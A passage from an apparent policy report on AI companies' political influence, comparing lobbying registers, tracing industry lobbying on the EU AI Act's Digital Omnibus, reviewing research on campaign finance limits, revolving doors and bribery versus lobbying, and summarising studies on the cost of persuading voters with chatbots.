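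| What the public sees | Spending, bills, lobbyists' names, and the chamber or agency they contacted | Spending within a band, number of lobbyists, EU laws of interest | Subjects, and the date and official for most arranged talks with senior officials | Officials contacted, subject and result sought |
| Heaviest penalty | $200,000 fine; five years in prison | Removal from the register | C$200,000 fine; two years in prison | Two years in prison |
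| Wait before former officials may lobby | One year, or two for senators and the most senior officials | Two years for commissioners, three for the Commission's president | Five years | One year |

An American voter could learn that the company had spent $400,000 lobbying the Senate on a specific safety bill, but not which senators it had met. Voters in Ireland or Canada could find out which minister the company had lobbied, but not how much it had spent.

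All four systems have gaps that companies can lawfully use. In the United States, a former senator need not register if he tells an AI company's staff whom to call and what to say but doesn't make the calls himself, and a founder need not register if he has dinner with senators a few times a year. Canada's monthly reports omit most policy discussions that an official started. In Ireland, a start-up with ten employees can lobby on its own behalf without registering. In Brussels, an unregistered lobbyist can meet junior officials and many of the diplomats who negotiate laws for national governments.

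The penalties look heavier than they are in practice. American prosecutors did not bring a criminal charge under the 1995 Act until 2020, when they charged Jack Abramoff, a lobbyist who had already served a prison sentence for corruption. Canada's commissioner cannot fine anyone and must refer suspected offences to the police.

### What the Brussels records show

Technology companies and their associations declared spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions in 2025, over 50 per cent more than four years earlier, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). They employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. In the first half of 2025 companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission, which drafts EU laws, and 232 with members of the European Parliament, and AI was often on the agenda (Digital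 Watch, *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*).

A newer count, *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) by the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, covers only organisations that declare at least €1 million each in lobbying spending. Among them, 23 technology companies and associations declare a total of €73 million, more than any other industry. Amazon declares €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Meta declares over €10 million, which is less than it spends in Washington in six months.

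These figures are rough. Companies declare spending in bands, update it once a year on a date they choose, and face no fine for errors. LobbyControl stresses under-reporting, and nine business lobbies raised their figures after it complained to the register's staff in 2025. But only €2.45 million of the €47.7 million in changes that the complaint led to was additions. The rest was spending that organisations had overstated or entries that left the register. Charities and other non-commercial groups declare their whole budgets instead of their lobbying costs, so nobody can use the register to compare their lobbying spending with that of companies.

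The meeting records are probably more useful. In 2025, 40 per cent of the meetings held by commissioners' personal staff were with companies and 29 per cent were with business associations. The share held with non-governmental organisations fell to 16 per cent, from 22 per cent under the previous Commission. One of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues cited a larger imbalance on AI, with industry accounting for 77 per cent of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on the subject in 2023.

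### From lobbying paper to law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. In November 2025, before most of those duties had taken effect, the Commission proposed to delay and loosen them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the proposals with what companies had asked for. The final law came out in July 2026, so it can now be compared with both.

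| What the industry asked for | What the Commission proposed | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, wanted a delay until at least 12 months after guidance or technical standards were ready | A delay of almost a year and a half | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration of AI systems; a third association, Dot Europe, wanted to spare companies that judge their own system not to be high-risk | No registration for systems that companies judge not to be high-risk | Companies must still register them |
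| Google wanted permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in every AI system and model | Wider permission | Wider permission |

The industry got the delay it wanted and part of what it wanted on data, but the registration requirement stayed because the member states and Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal to delete it. The final text also includes changes the trade associations had not requested. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited uses of AI and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office, and the European Parliament's announcement, *AI Act* (2026), gives equal prominence to a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of people.

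It is harder to say whether the industry caused the delay. The technical standards that companies need to comply were late, which gave the Commission its own reason to delay, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had already singled out the AI Act for deregulation. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026) finds that seven of the eight changes it examines across the whole package match industry positions, but the two campaign groups chose which changes to trace, and a different selection might have produced a different result. However, the Commission drew heavily on workshops where 114 of the 138 participants came from companies and nine from civil society. Officials who hear the same request from almost everyone at a workshop may come to think of it as common sense.

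The companies did not regard the result as a victory. Meta told the Irish government, which was about to chair meetings of EU ministers, that the package "falls significantly short" and asked for a pause on further digital laws. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, similarly argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only bought Brussels time. But the delay is valuable to companies, which can sell high-risk systems for another 16 months without meeting the new duties and spend those months asking for further changes.

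The register played a small part in this comparison, which relied mainly on the companies' replies to a public consultation and on letters to governments. For the package's privacy rules, the campaigners found a Google paper on the website of Germany's lobbying register, which publishes the position papers that lobbyists send to officials. The paper contained Google's proposed wording for an article of EU law. The EU's register does not collect such papers, so it would have shown how much Google spends on lobbying and which laws interest it, but not the wording it wanted.

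No European lobbying register covers pressure that companies apply through the US government, either. In February 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, said the company would turn to President Trump when it felt EU rules discriminated against it, and a week later Mark Zuckerberg urged US senators to push back against European digital laws.

### What companies do besides lobbying

Even a complete list of meetings would give an incomplete picture of lobbying. Drawing on press articles, Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. A register that records the subject of a meeting but not the company's position would not show this difference. The largest members of a trade association can also steer it, so an official who hears from the association may mistake one company's preference for the view of a whole industry.

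Control of information came up in nine of the 17 interviews. Companies know how they trained their models and what went wrong in testing, and can choose which parts to share. A former congressional staffer described another technique, keeping the argument on engineering details. Legislators then have to debate subjects the company knows better, and groups without engineers drop out of the discussion. Only one interviewee mentioned the cruder method of overwhelming officials with documents.

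None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The paper also warns against saying that industry has "captured" AI policy while the rules are still under debate.

### What companies put in writing

One entirely public channel is the written comments that US federal agencies usually have to invite and consider when they plan a rule. These comments do not count as lobbying contacts under the 1995 Act, but anyone can read them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used them in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* to test the common fear that AI companies flood regulators with technical evidence that favours the companies.

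The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They dropped comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, and the team checked its output against comments they had marked up by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for organisations that comment often.

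For a comment of typical length, their model gives these numbers of cited sources:

| Commenter | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Over half of the commenters cited their own work at least once, and businesses were not unusual in doing so. Of the 38 organisations that produced 55 per cent of these self-citations, ten were businesses and 13 were civil society groups. About 42 per cent of the research articles that commenters cited were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

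Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. They find it telling that an industry that calls for evidence-based policy supplies less evidence than its critics. The point is fair, but citations are a narrow measure of evidence. Tran and colleagues count only cited sources, so they miss cases where a company describes its own unpublished safety tests, which adds information nobody else has. They also left out supplementary attachments, where some commenters put their research.

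The study does not measure whether comments changed any rule, since many of the 40 proceedings have not yet produced one. The earlier research it reviews is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. Perhaps companies cite little in public comments because they can make their case more effectively in private.

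### Waiting periods and waivers

Some former officials have contacts that newcomers lack. Wei and colleagues report that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a public policy executive at Microsoft, and that Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Cooling-off periods are meant to weaken this advantage. In the United States, they bar former officials from contacting certain former colleagues to influence them, usually for a year. Former officials can generally still take the job immediately and advise the company's other lobbyists. A separate, permanent ban covers specific cases, such as a contract the official handled in the executive branch, but usually not general policy.

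Canada's five-year lobbying ban is much stricter, and long enough for most of a minister's contacts to have moved on. But a former minister can still join a company as an employee if lobbying is not a significant part of the job, and the commissioner can grant exemptions. France vets the private work of former ministers for three years, but how strict this is depends on the conditions that the authority sets and enforces. Cédric O left the French government in 2022 and was lobbying for Mistral by 2023. The AI Accountability Lab lists him as one of the company's shareholders and advisers.

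Officials can also bring financial interests into government. American law makes it a crime for executive officials to take part in a matter that affects their own finances, but whoever appointed them can waive the rule in writing if the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy in 2025, received a waiver for each subject that year. He worked for the government part-time and remained a partner in his investment firm.

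In November 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with AI ties that his policies could help. His disclosures classified 438 of the investments as software or hardware, although the companies marketed themselves as AI businesses or offered AI services. Sacks called the story a "nothing burger", and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had decided which AI holdings he had to sell, and that the job had cost him money. He had sold stakes in several large technology companies.

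The White House wanted Sacks for the job and also decided whether his investments disqualified him, which is a weakness in the procedure. The waivers made his position lawful, and the newspaper did not show that he chose any policy to enrich himself.

### Does disclosure do more than keep a record?

A sceptic could say that disclosure rules record influence without reducing it. Technology companies' declared spending in Brussels has risen each time campaigners have published the figures, and the Omnibus went ahead even though anyone could look up who had met whom. Disclosure works by embarrassing companies, and a company has little reason to be embarrassed about lobbying for a delay, which is legal.

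The best argument for disclosure is that other rules depend on the records. US law makes it an offence for registered lobbyists and their employers to give members of Congress gifts that the chambers' rules forbid, so the register determines whom the ban covers. Canada's five-year lobbying ban would be almost impossible to enforce if nobody recorded who had lobbied. The *Times* could count Sacks's holdings because he had to file them. In Brussels, access depends on registration, so the institutions can withdraw it as a penalty. In February 2024 the European Parliament withdrew the entry badges of Amazon's lobbyists because the company had not sent executives to hearings about its warehouses.

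Tying restrictions to registration gives people a reason to stay just below the threshold, as the unregistered advisers in Washington do. Amazon did not lobby less after losing its badges, and has since raised its declared lobbying budget by €2 million in a single year. LobbyControl wants a compulsory register with fines and a "firewall" that would keep technology companies away from decisions on digital rights, modelled on the EU's commitment to shield health policy from tobacco companies.

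A firewall would deprive regulators of more useful information in AI than it does in tobacco. Health ministries can tell that smoking is harmful without help from cigarette makers, but regulators who write a test for AI models need to know how developers build the models and how the models fail. In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. An interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study recalled that a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials to brief Congress, and said they mixed helpful expertise with points that suited the company.

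Wei and colleagues would reduce this dependence by building up technical knowledge inside government and civil society, so that officials can check what companies tell them. *Law Proofing the Future* would prefer no special rules for AI, but that seems a worse answer, because legislators who decide against an AI law also rely on someone's account of the risks. Building up technical knowledge costs money, and companies are already offering to help. One interviewee said that some government posts depend on outside funding, which companies can supply. None of the four registers would reliably show a citizen that a company was paying for the engineer who advises on its safety test.

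## What does the evidence say about whether limits change policy?

A limit on political money can work as legislators intended without changing policy. It may change who wins elections but not what the winners do, or it may change what officials do even if the same people win. Donors may also move their money to something the limit doesn't cover, such as lobbying. The evidence is fairly good on how limits affect who wins, disputed on how they affect policy, and thin on where donors move their money.

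All of this research is hard to interpret because companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. A politician who takes oil money and votes for oil companies might have voted that way without the money. The most convincing studies use either an experiment or a rule that changed for reasons outside the affected politicians' control.

### Who wins

In 2016 Brazil began to cap spending in mayoral elections. Each town's cap depended on what candidates there had spent four years earlier, and a jump in the formula gave some towns a noticeably tighter cap than others that were otherwise very similar. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, compared towns on either side of the jump. In towns with tighter caps, more candidates stood, and they were less wealthy and relied less on their own money. Sitting mayors were also less likely to be re-elected. But schools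 and health services did not noticeably improve in the short run. The main weakness is that the comparison covers only towns near the jump and a single round of local elections.

Fouirnaies (2018), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, reached a similar conclusion for Britain. He collected spending data on more than 58,000 candidates for the House of Commons between 1885 and 2010. Parliament changed the formula for the limits several times, affecting some constituencies but not others, so he could compare the two groups. Where the limit rose, campaigns became more expensive, fewer people stood, and sitting MPs gained a larger advantage in both money and votes. The formula treats rural and urban seats differently, though, so other changes in the countryside at the same time could distort the result.

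French local elections offer a third test, because candidates in districts with more than 9,000 inhabitants face a spending limit and can claim public money for their costs. *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes*, by Broberg, Pons and Tricaud, compares districts just above and just below that threshold. Races for departmental councils were closer in the districts above it, and new candidates and previous runners-up did better. Incumbents won less often, partly because fewer of them stood again. The winners were no better qualified or more representative. Since both rules start at the same population, the comparison can't separate the effect of the spending limit from that of the public money.

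In all three countries, tighter rules seem to have helped challengers, which counts against the objection that spending caps protect incumbents. But a cap can only have this effect if it is low enough to reduce someone's spending. The People's Action Party spent only about two thirds of what the law allowed in 2025, so there is little reason to expect the Brazilian result in Singapore.

The American evidence is mostly about outside spending. When the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United* in 2010, 23 states had to drop bans on independent expenditure by companies, and 15 of those states had also banned it for unions. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) compared these states with the others before and after the decision. It found that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning a seat in a state's lower house by about 4 percentage points, and by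 10 or more in several states.

*After Citizens United* (Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, 2020) also found that Republicans gained. *Is Campaign Spending a Cause or an Effect?* (Harvey, 2019) found the same in the states that lost their limits on campaign spending after *Buckley* in 1976. The states with bans in 2010 were not a random selection, which weakens the studies of that year. Some of them, such as West Virginia and Tennessee, were already moving towards the Republicans for other reasons, and 2010 was a Republican landslide.

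La Raja and Schaffner (2012) used an older approach and reached a different answer. Across 49 states between 1935 and 2009, they found that bans on corporate and union spending had little or no effect on which party governed, how often incumbents won or how heavily states taxed companies. Their study covers a much longer period, but for most of it the states chose their own rules. If states with powerful companies were more likely to ban corporate spending, bans could have reduced that power yet left those states looking the same as states where companies had been weaker all along. The studies of *Citizens United* avoid most of this problem because the Court imposed the change.

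None of these partisan effects would apply directly to AI, because companies in general lean Republican while the two AI networks give to candidates in both parties.

### What officials do

Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, studied laws instead of election results in the same 23 states. They compared each state that lost its ban with a weighted mixture of states that had never had one, chosen so that the mixture's policies closely tracked the state's from 2000 to 2009. They used any gap that opened between the two from 2010 to 2016 as their estimate of the effect of *Citizens United*.

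The top rate of corporate income tax fell by about 4 per cent relative to the twins, so a rate of 7 per cent would fall to about 6.7. The fall was about 8 per cent in the eight states that had banned spending by companies but not by unions. Laws on lawsuits also shifted in favour of defendants, which helps most large companies. Gilens and colleagues found no significant change in laws on abortion, guns or the government's power to seize property, where companies have no strong common interest. This suggests that the tax cuts came from companies' influence and not just from a general move to the right.

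Outside spending by companies and unions more than doubled in the affected states but still came to only about a fifth of what candidates for state office raised. Gilens and colleagues suggest that companies may not need to spend much, as long as politicians know that companies are watching and could spend more.

Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, studied the same event and found no detectable effect. They compared percentage changes in the affected states with those in the others, without building twins. They looked at personal income tax, sales tax, tax revenue and special tax deals for individual firms, as well as the corporate tax rate. They think their method is more robust because building artificial twins requires more judgment calls.

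The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Slattery and colleagues estimate that the ruling cut the top corporate tax rate by 5 per cent, slightly more than the 4 per cent estimate they reject. Unlike the other team's, their margin of error includes zero. They say they can rule out only cuts larger than 10 to 20 per cent, so their result is consistent with a 4 per cent fall. It does rule out the more alarming predictions from 2010 that companies would take over state tax policy.

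Is a 4 per cent cut large? Slattery and colleagues call it economically small and put it at 0.28 percentage points. A company with $100 million of taxable profit in a state would save:

$100 million × 0.0028 = $280,000 a year

That is a good return if the company spent little on the election, and every other profitable company in the state gets the same cut. But the ruling lifted only one kind of restriction, in states that kept their limits on gifts to candidates, so its effects do not show what would happen if a country with no limits adopted Canada's whole system.

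Newer work has not settled the matter. *15 Years After Citizens United* (2025), a report from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that states that lost their bans adopted more pro-business policies. *Money and State Politics* (Pastore 2026), an article in a Bates College politics journal, also finds that state policy moved in directions companies tend to favour. Both rely on the same change in the same 23 states as the two earlier studies, so they add little independent evidence.

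### Who gets a meeting

The best experiment in this field, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016), tested whether donors get more access to officials. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to meet local supporters who wanted a chemical banned. All the supporters had given to political campaigns, but the group told only 64 offices, chosen at random, that they were donors. The email to the other 127 called them constituents and was otherwise the same. The table shows how senior a person each office offered for the meeting.

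| The office offered a meeting with | Supporters described as constituents | Supporters described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anybody at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were not much more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. Because the wording was assigned at random, the offices' existing opinions cannot explain the difference. The email did not say that the supporters had given to that particular member, so the offices were not simply repaying a favour. They may have hoped for a future gift, wanted to discourage one to an opponent, or taken the word "donor" as a sign that the group cared more about the issue.

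The percentages rest on small numbers. Eight offices offered donors a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, and three offered constituents the same. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance, but the gap for members alone would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The experiment involved only one group, one bill and one party. It can't show whether meetings change laws, because only nine members signed up to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the donor and constituent arms, and the House never voted on it.

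Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no such advantage when they sent freedom of information requests to local governments in five states. The two results are compatible because officials have a legal duty to answer an information request, which a clerk usually handles, while a member of Congress can choose whom to see. This suggests that donors get the biggest advantage where officials have the most discretion.

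### What lobbyists sell

Companies spend more on lobbying than on direct gifts to candidates, so it matters whether they are paying for expertise, which might improve the law, or for connections, which mostly improve the client's chances of getting the policy it wants.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tracks the fees of Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When a senator left office, the fees earned by that senator's former staff fell immediately, by 24 per cent on average, and stayed lower. The lobbyists still knew as much about the law, so the drop must have come from losing their contact. The fees measure what clients were willing to pay, and clients may overestimate what a contact achieves.

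In Washington, a lobbyist's contacts lose value when a senator he knows retires or loses an election. In Singapore, where one party keeps winning, a former official's colleagues may stay in power for the rest of his career, so a short cooling-off period would do less to weaken his connections.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi analysed US federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign. When politicians moved to a different committee, the lobbyists connected to them tended to switch to that committee's issues. Lobbyists with expertise earned more than those without it, but the premium for connections was considerably larger. A donation is an imperfect sign of a relationship, and the study did not measure whether any law changed.

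*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) estimates how much lobbying changes a policy's chance of becoming law. Kang gathered data on all the energy bills in the 2007–08 Congress and on energy companies' lobbying spending, then estimated a model in which firms on both sides of a bill spend money to change its chances. Lobbying changed the probability that a policy would become law by a very small amount, but the average return on the money was over 130 per cent because energy policies are worth so much to the companies they affect. These figures depend on the model being right about how firms behave and what each policy was worth to them.

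A small effect can pay well when the stakes are large. If our AI company would lose $1 billion from a compulsory safety test, and lobbying reduces the chance of the test becoming law by only one percentage point, the lobbying is worth:

$1 billion × 0.01 = $10 million

That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

### Why is there so little money in politics?

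If political money buys valuable policies, companies should be spending far more on politics than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock noticed this puzzle in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) is the best-known paper on it. Candidates, parties and political groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year.

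Their most striking example is the sugar subsidy, which an earlier study by the economist Thomas Stratmann estimated Congress would have ended in 1985 without the industry's gifts. The gifts came to $192,000 and the subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over five years. If the estimate is right, each dollar given returned about $26,000. Companies would have little reason to pass up such a return, yet 40 per cent of the 500 largest American companies did not have a political action committee (PAC), a fund through which a company's managers may give limited sums to candidates. Those that had one seldom used it fully, and the average PAC gift was $1,700 when the law allowed $10,000.

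Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that campaign contributions buy donors very little. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to make legislators less helpful to the donor. They then ran their own test, using scores from 0 to 100 for how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most two points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican added more than 30. The effect of the money disappeared when they compared each legislator only with their own record over time.

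On their account, giving to politics is mostly a form of consumption, like giving to charity. People do it because they care about a cause or because a friend asked. The executives of 12 large corporations gave on average about $51 a year for every $100,000 they earned, close to the share of national income spent on all campaigns.

That explanation fits most donors but fits the largest AI donors badly. Marc Andreessen gave Leading the Future $25 million over a two-year cycle, or $12.5 million a year. At the executives' rate, he would need an annual income of about $25 billion to give that much. Very few people gave on that scale in 2003. The Roosevelt Institute reports that billionaires' election spending has grown 163-fold since *Citizens United*, and that more than 80 per cent of what they spent in 2024 went through channels the law had previously closed.

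Other researchers accept that there is little money but not that it has little effect. Counting votes may miss most of the influence, because a company that gets a clause removed in committee never needs a vote on it. Donors may also give most to undecided legislators and nothing to those who already agree, in which case gifts could work well and still show no link with votes. Kalla and Broockman add that a donor who gives to a few politicians may influence many others who hope to be next. Fairshake's method is also supposed to influence politicians beyond those it spends money on. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who count only the money spent to police who judge the role of guns in robberies by the number of shots fired.

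Companies also have a reason to hold back even if lobbying is profitable. A company that gets a rule abolished pays the whole cost, but its competitors share the benefit, so each would rather another company paid. This free-riding problem is weaker in an industry with a few giants, such as AI, because each giant gets a large share of the benefit.

Kang's result may be the most useful answer to the puzzle. A return of 130 per cent is high but not extraordinary, unlike $26,000 for a dollar. The sugar estimate was probably wrong, and if true returns are closer to Kang's, there is much less left to explain. Companies would be underspending a little, or wary of the risk and bad publicity.

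### Does the money move elsewhere?

The standard argument against limits is that they only move influence from one route to another. As the law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan wrote in 1999, "political money, like water, has to go somewhere".

There is some evidence that companies substitute one form of influence for another. According to Slattery and colleagues, the political scientist Simon Weschle found that *Citizens United* weakened the incentive for revolving-door jobs by making outside spending legal. A company that can help politicians with advertisements has less need to offer them jobs. If the effect also runs the other way, a country that bans outside spending should expect more job offers to politicians, which would make cooling-off periods more important.

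Companies can also seek political influence through charitable giving. Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and Trebbi (2020) found in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that the foundations of large American companies gave more to charities linked to members of Congress when those members sat on committees that mattered to the companies. They estimated that about 6 per cent of corporate charity was political in this sense. That was two and a half times what the companies gave through PACs, and no campaign finance report lists it as political.

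But the comparison with water overstates the case. Spencer and Wood (2014), in *Citizens United, States Divided*, found that independent spending rose about twice as much in the states that lost their bans as in the others. Companies in those states would have had little reason to start paying for advertisements if they had already been getting the same influence by other means, so the bans must have been limiting their influence to some extent. Slattery and colleagues do not rule out the opposite reading, that taxes did not change because the bans had never limited companies' influence.

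### When companies bribe and when they lobby

When a country stops bribery, companies may become honest, or they may look for a lawful way to get the same result. *Bribes, Lobbying, and Development* (Harstad and Svensson, 2011) models this choice. A company that dislikes a rule can comply with it, bribe an official to overlook it, or lobby the government to change it.

A bribe helps only the company that pays it, while a change in the law helps every company in the industry. *Eight Questions about Corruption* (Svensson, 2005) gives the example of an import tariff. A change in the law also tends to last, whereas a bribed official can come back next year and ask for more, and will do so if the company has grown. Bribes therefore rise with the size of the company much faster than the cost of changing a law does, so small firms bribe and large ones lobby.

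Here is a much simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose the compulsory safety test costs a company 10 per cent of its revenue every year. An inspector will overlook it for half as much, 5 per cent. Persuading the legislature to abolish the test costs $20 million, once. Over ten years, ignoring interest and growth, lobbying is cheaper than bribery if:

revenue × 0.05 × 10 > $20 million

That is true for any company with revenue above $40 million a year. Now suppose the government starts jailing people for bribery. The inspector wants more money for the risk, and the company has to allow for fines, so bribery now costs 15 per cent of revenue. The table gives the ten-year cost of each choice for three companies.

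| | Revenue of $10 million | Revenue of $30 million | Revenue of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the test | $10 million | $30 million | $100 million |
| Bribe the inspector, weak enforcement | $5 million | $15 million | $50 million |
| Bribe the inspector, strict enforcement | $15 million | $45 million | $150 million |
| Lobby to abolish the test | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
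| Cheapest choice under weak enforcement | Bribe | Bribe | Lobby |
| Cheapest choice under strict enforcement | Take the test | Lobby | Lobby |

Strict enforcement makes the smallest company obey the law, as the government intended. It leads the middle company to lobby instead of bribe, and it doesn't affect the largest, which never needed to bribe anyone. The middle company's switch matters most because its bribes left the test in place for honest competitors, while successful lobbying would remove the test for everybody, including the small company that had just started to comply.

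The switch isn't necessarily bad. I assumed that spending $20 million always works, but a legislature can refuse, opponents can argue back, and a lobbying register can make the attempt public. None of these protections apply when an inspector takes a bribe. The rule may also be worth repealing.

In Harstad and Svensson's model, strict penalties for corruption can do harm in poor countries. The Journalist's Resource's *Bribes, lobbying and development* quotes their finding that tough penalties make firms more likely to lobby but also raise the price of a bribe. Firms that expect to pay more in bribes as they grow may decide not to grow, and so never reach the size at which lobbying is worthwhile. They therefore suggest lighter penalties in poor countries. Singapore, by contrast, has large companies and well-paid officials, so the model would predict little bribery and a lot of lobbying there.

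The evidence for the model is limited. In *Political institutions, lobbying and corruption*, Campos and Giovannoni (2017) used a survey of about 6,000 firms in 26 countries of Central and Eastern Europe, though firms may lie in surveys about bribes. They argue that bribery and lobbying are fundamentally different, because companies bribe the people who enforce rules and lobby the people who make them. They also argue that a country's political institutions affect which one firms choose, and put less weight on how rich the country is. Macher, Mayo and Weymouth point out that a company can bribe and lobby at once, and that researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

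The Singaporean businessmen who entertained S. Iswaran do not fit the model well, since both already had government contracts and neither seems to have wanted a rule changed. A proper test would follow the same companies through a crackdown on bribery and see whether they took up lobbying. Singapore would be an obvious place to run this test, but it has no lobbying records to use.

### How far this applies to AI

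Of these findings, those on lobbying probably apply best to AI. Like energy companies in 2007, AI companies now face technical bills in Congress that could cost them a great deal and that few voters follow in detail. Connections should be worth at least as much in a new field, where officials have fewer people to ask.

The tax studies are a weaker guide to AI policy, because Gilens and colleagues found effects only where nearly all companies wanted the same thing. AI companies agree on some things, such as wanting cheap power for data centres, but Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors have funded opposite sides of the debate over state AI laws. Where an industry is divided, limits on money may change the amount of campaigning without changing the outcome. Voters who never notice a small cut in corporate tax have also noticed AI, as the 2026 midterms showed, which should make it harder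 for donors to influence policy without public scrutiny.

Donations also matter less for access to the largest AI companies than to a campaign group like CREDO Action. A minister or senator will see the head of OpenAI whether or not he has donated to anyone. The experiment by Kalla and Broockman is more relevant to the company's critics, who might have to bring donors along to be heard by the same officials. A contribution limit would make access more equal among citizens, but it would do little to reduce the company's advantage over them.

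Researchers will also struggle to repeat these studies for AI, because the most important AI rules will come from a few decisions in a few capitals. The teams that studied *Citizens United* had 23 affected states, yearly tax rates and seven to ten years of results, and they still disagree about a 4 per cent effect. If the industry's money makes Congress five percentage points more likely to override state AI laws, researchers will not be able to tell from the vote, even though a shift of that size could be worth more to the industry than everything it spent in 2026.

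## Which sources of AI firms' power do these rules not reach?

Spending caps, contribution limits and lobbying registers track money, gifts and meetings, but an AI company can gain influence with little change in any of these. Its models make campaigning and lobbying cheaper, and its chatbot answers voters' questions about politics. Governments may come to rely on it for tax revenue and military technology, and its engineers know things about its products that regulators don't.

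### Cheaper persuasion

A spending cap limits what a campaign pays, which is only a rough guide to how many voters it persuades. If AI halves the cost of winning a vote, a campaign can win twice as many votes under the same cap.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that cost for the United States. In their first experiment, people either watched a video or chatted with a model that had instructions to persuade them. Both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. The gain was about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points a month later. The researchers then worked out what it costs to get a voter to watch or chat when nobody is paying them to take part in a study. A YouTube advertisement costs about 5 cents per showing. They assumed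 that a real advertisement has only 1 per cent of its effect in the experiment, so it wins one vote in 2,000 showings:

$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per vote

| Method | Cost per person reached | Share persuaded a month later | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
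| Chatbot, users of a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

The comparison favours the chatbot because the researchers counted only 1 per cent of the advertisement's effect but all of the chatbot's. That 1 per cent was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. At the median estimate of 14 per cent, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7, far below any of the chatbot figures.

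Models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements in survey experiments. On college fees for immigrants, the models raised support by 20 points on average, compared with 14 for the campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 14 and 6. Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least.

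However, better arguments don't solve the problem of finding people to argue with. In the 2025 study, running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all the rest of the money was spent on getting people to talk to it. The survey site had only about 110,000 American users. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would have won an estimated 57,000 votes.

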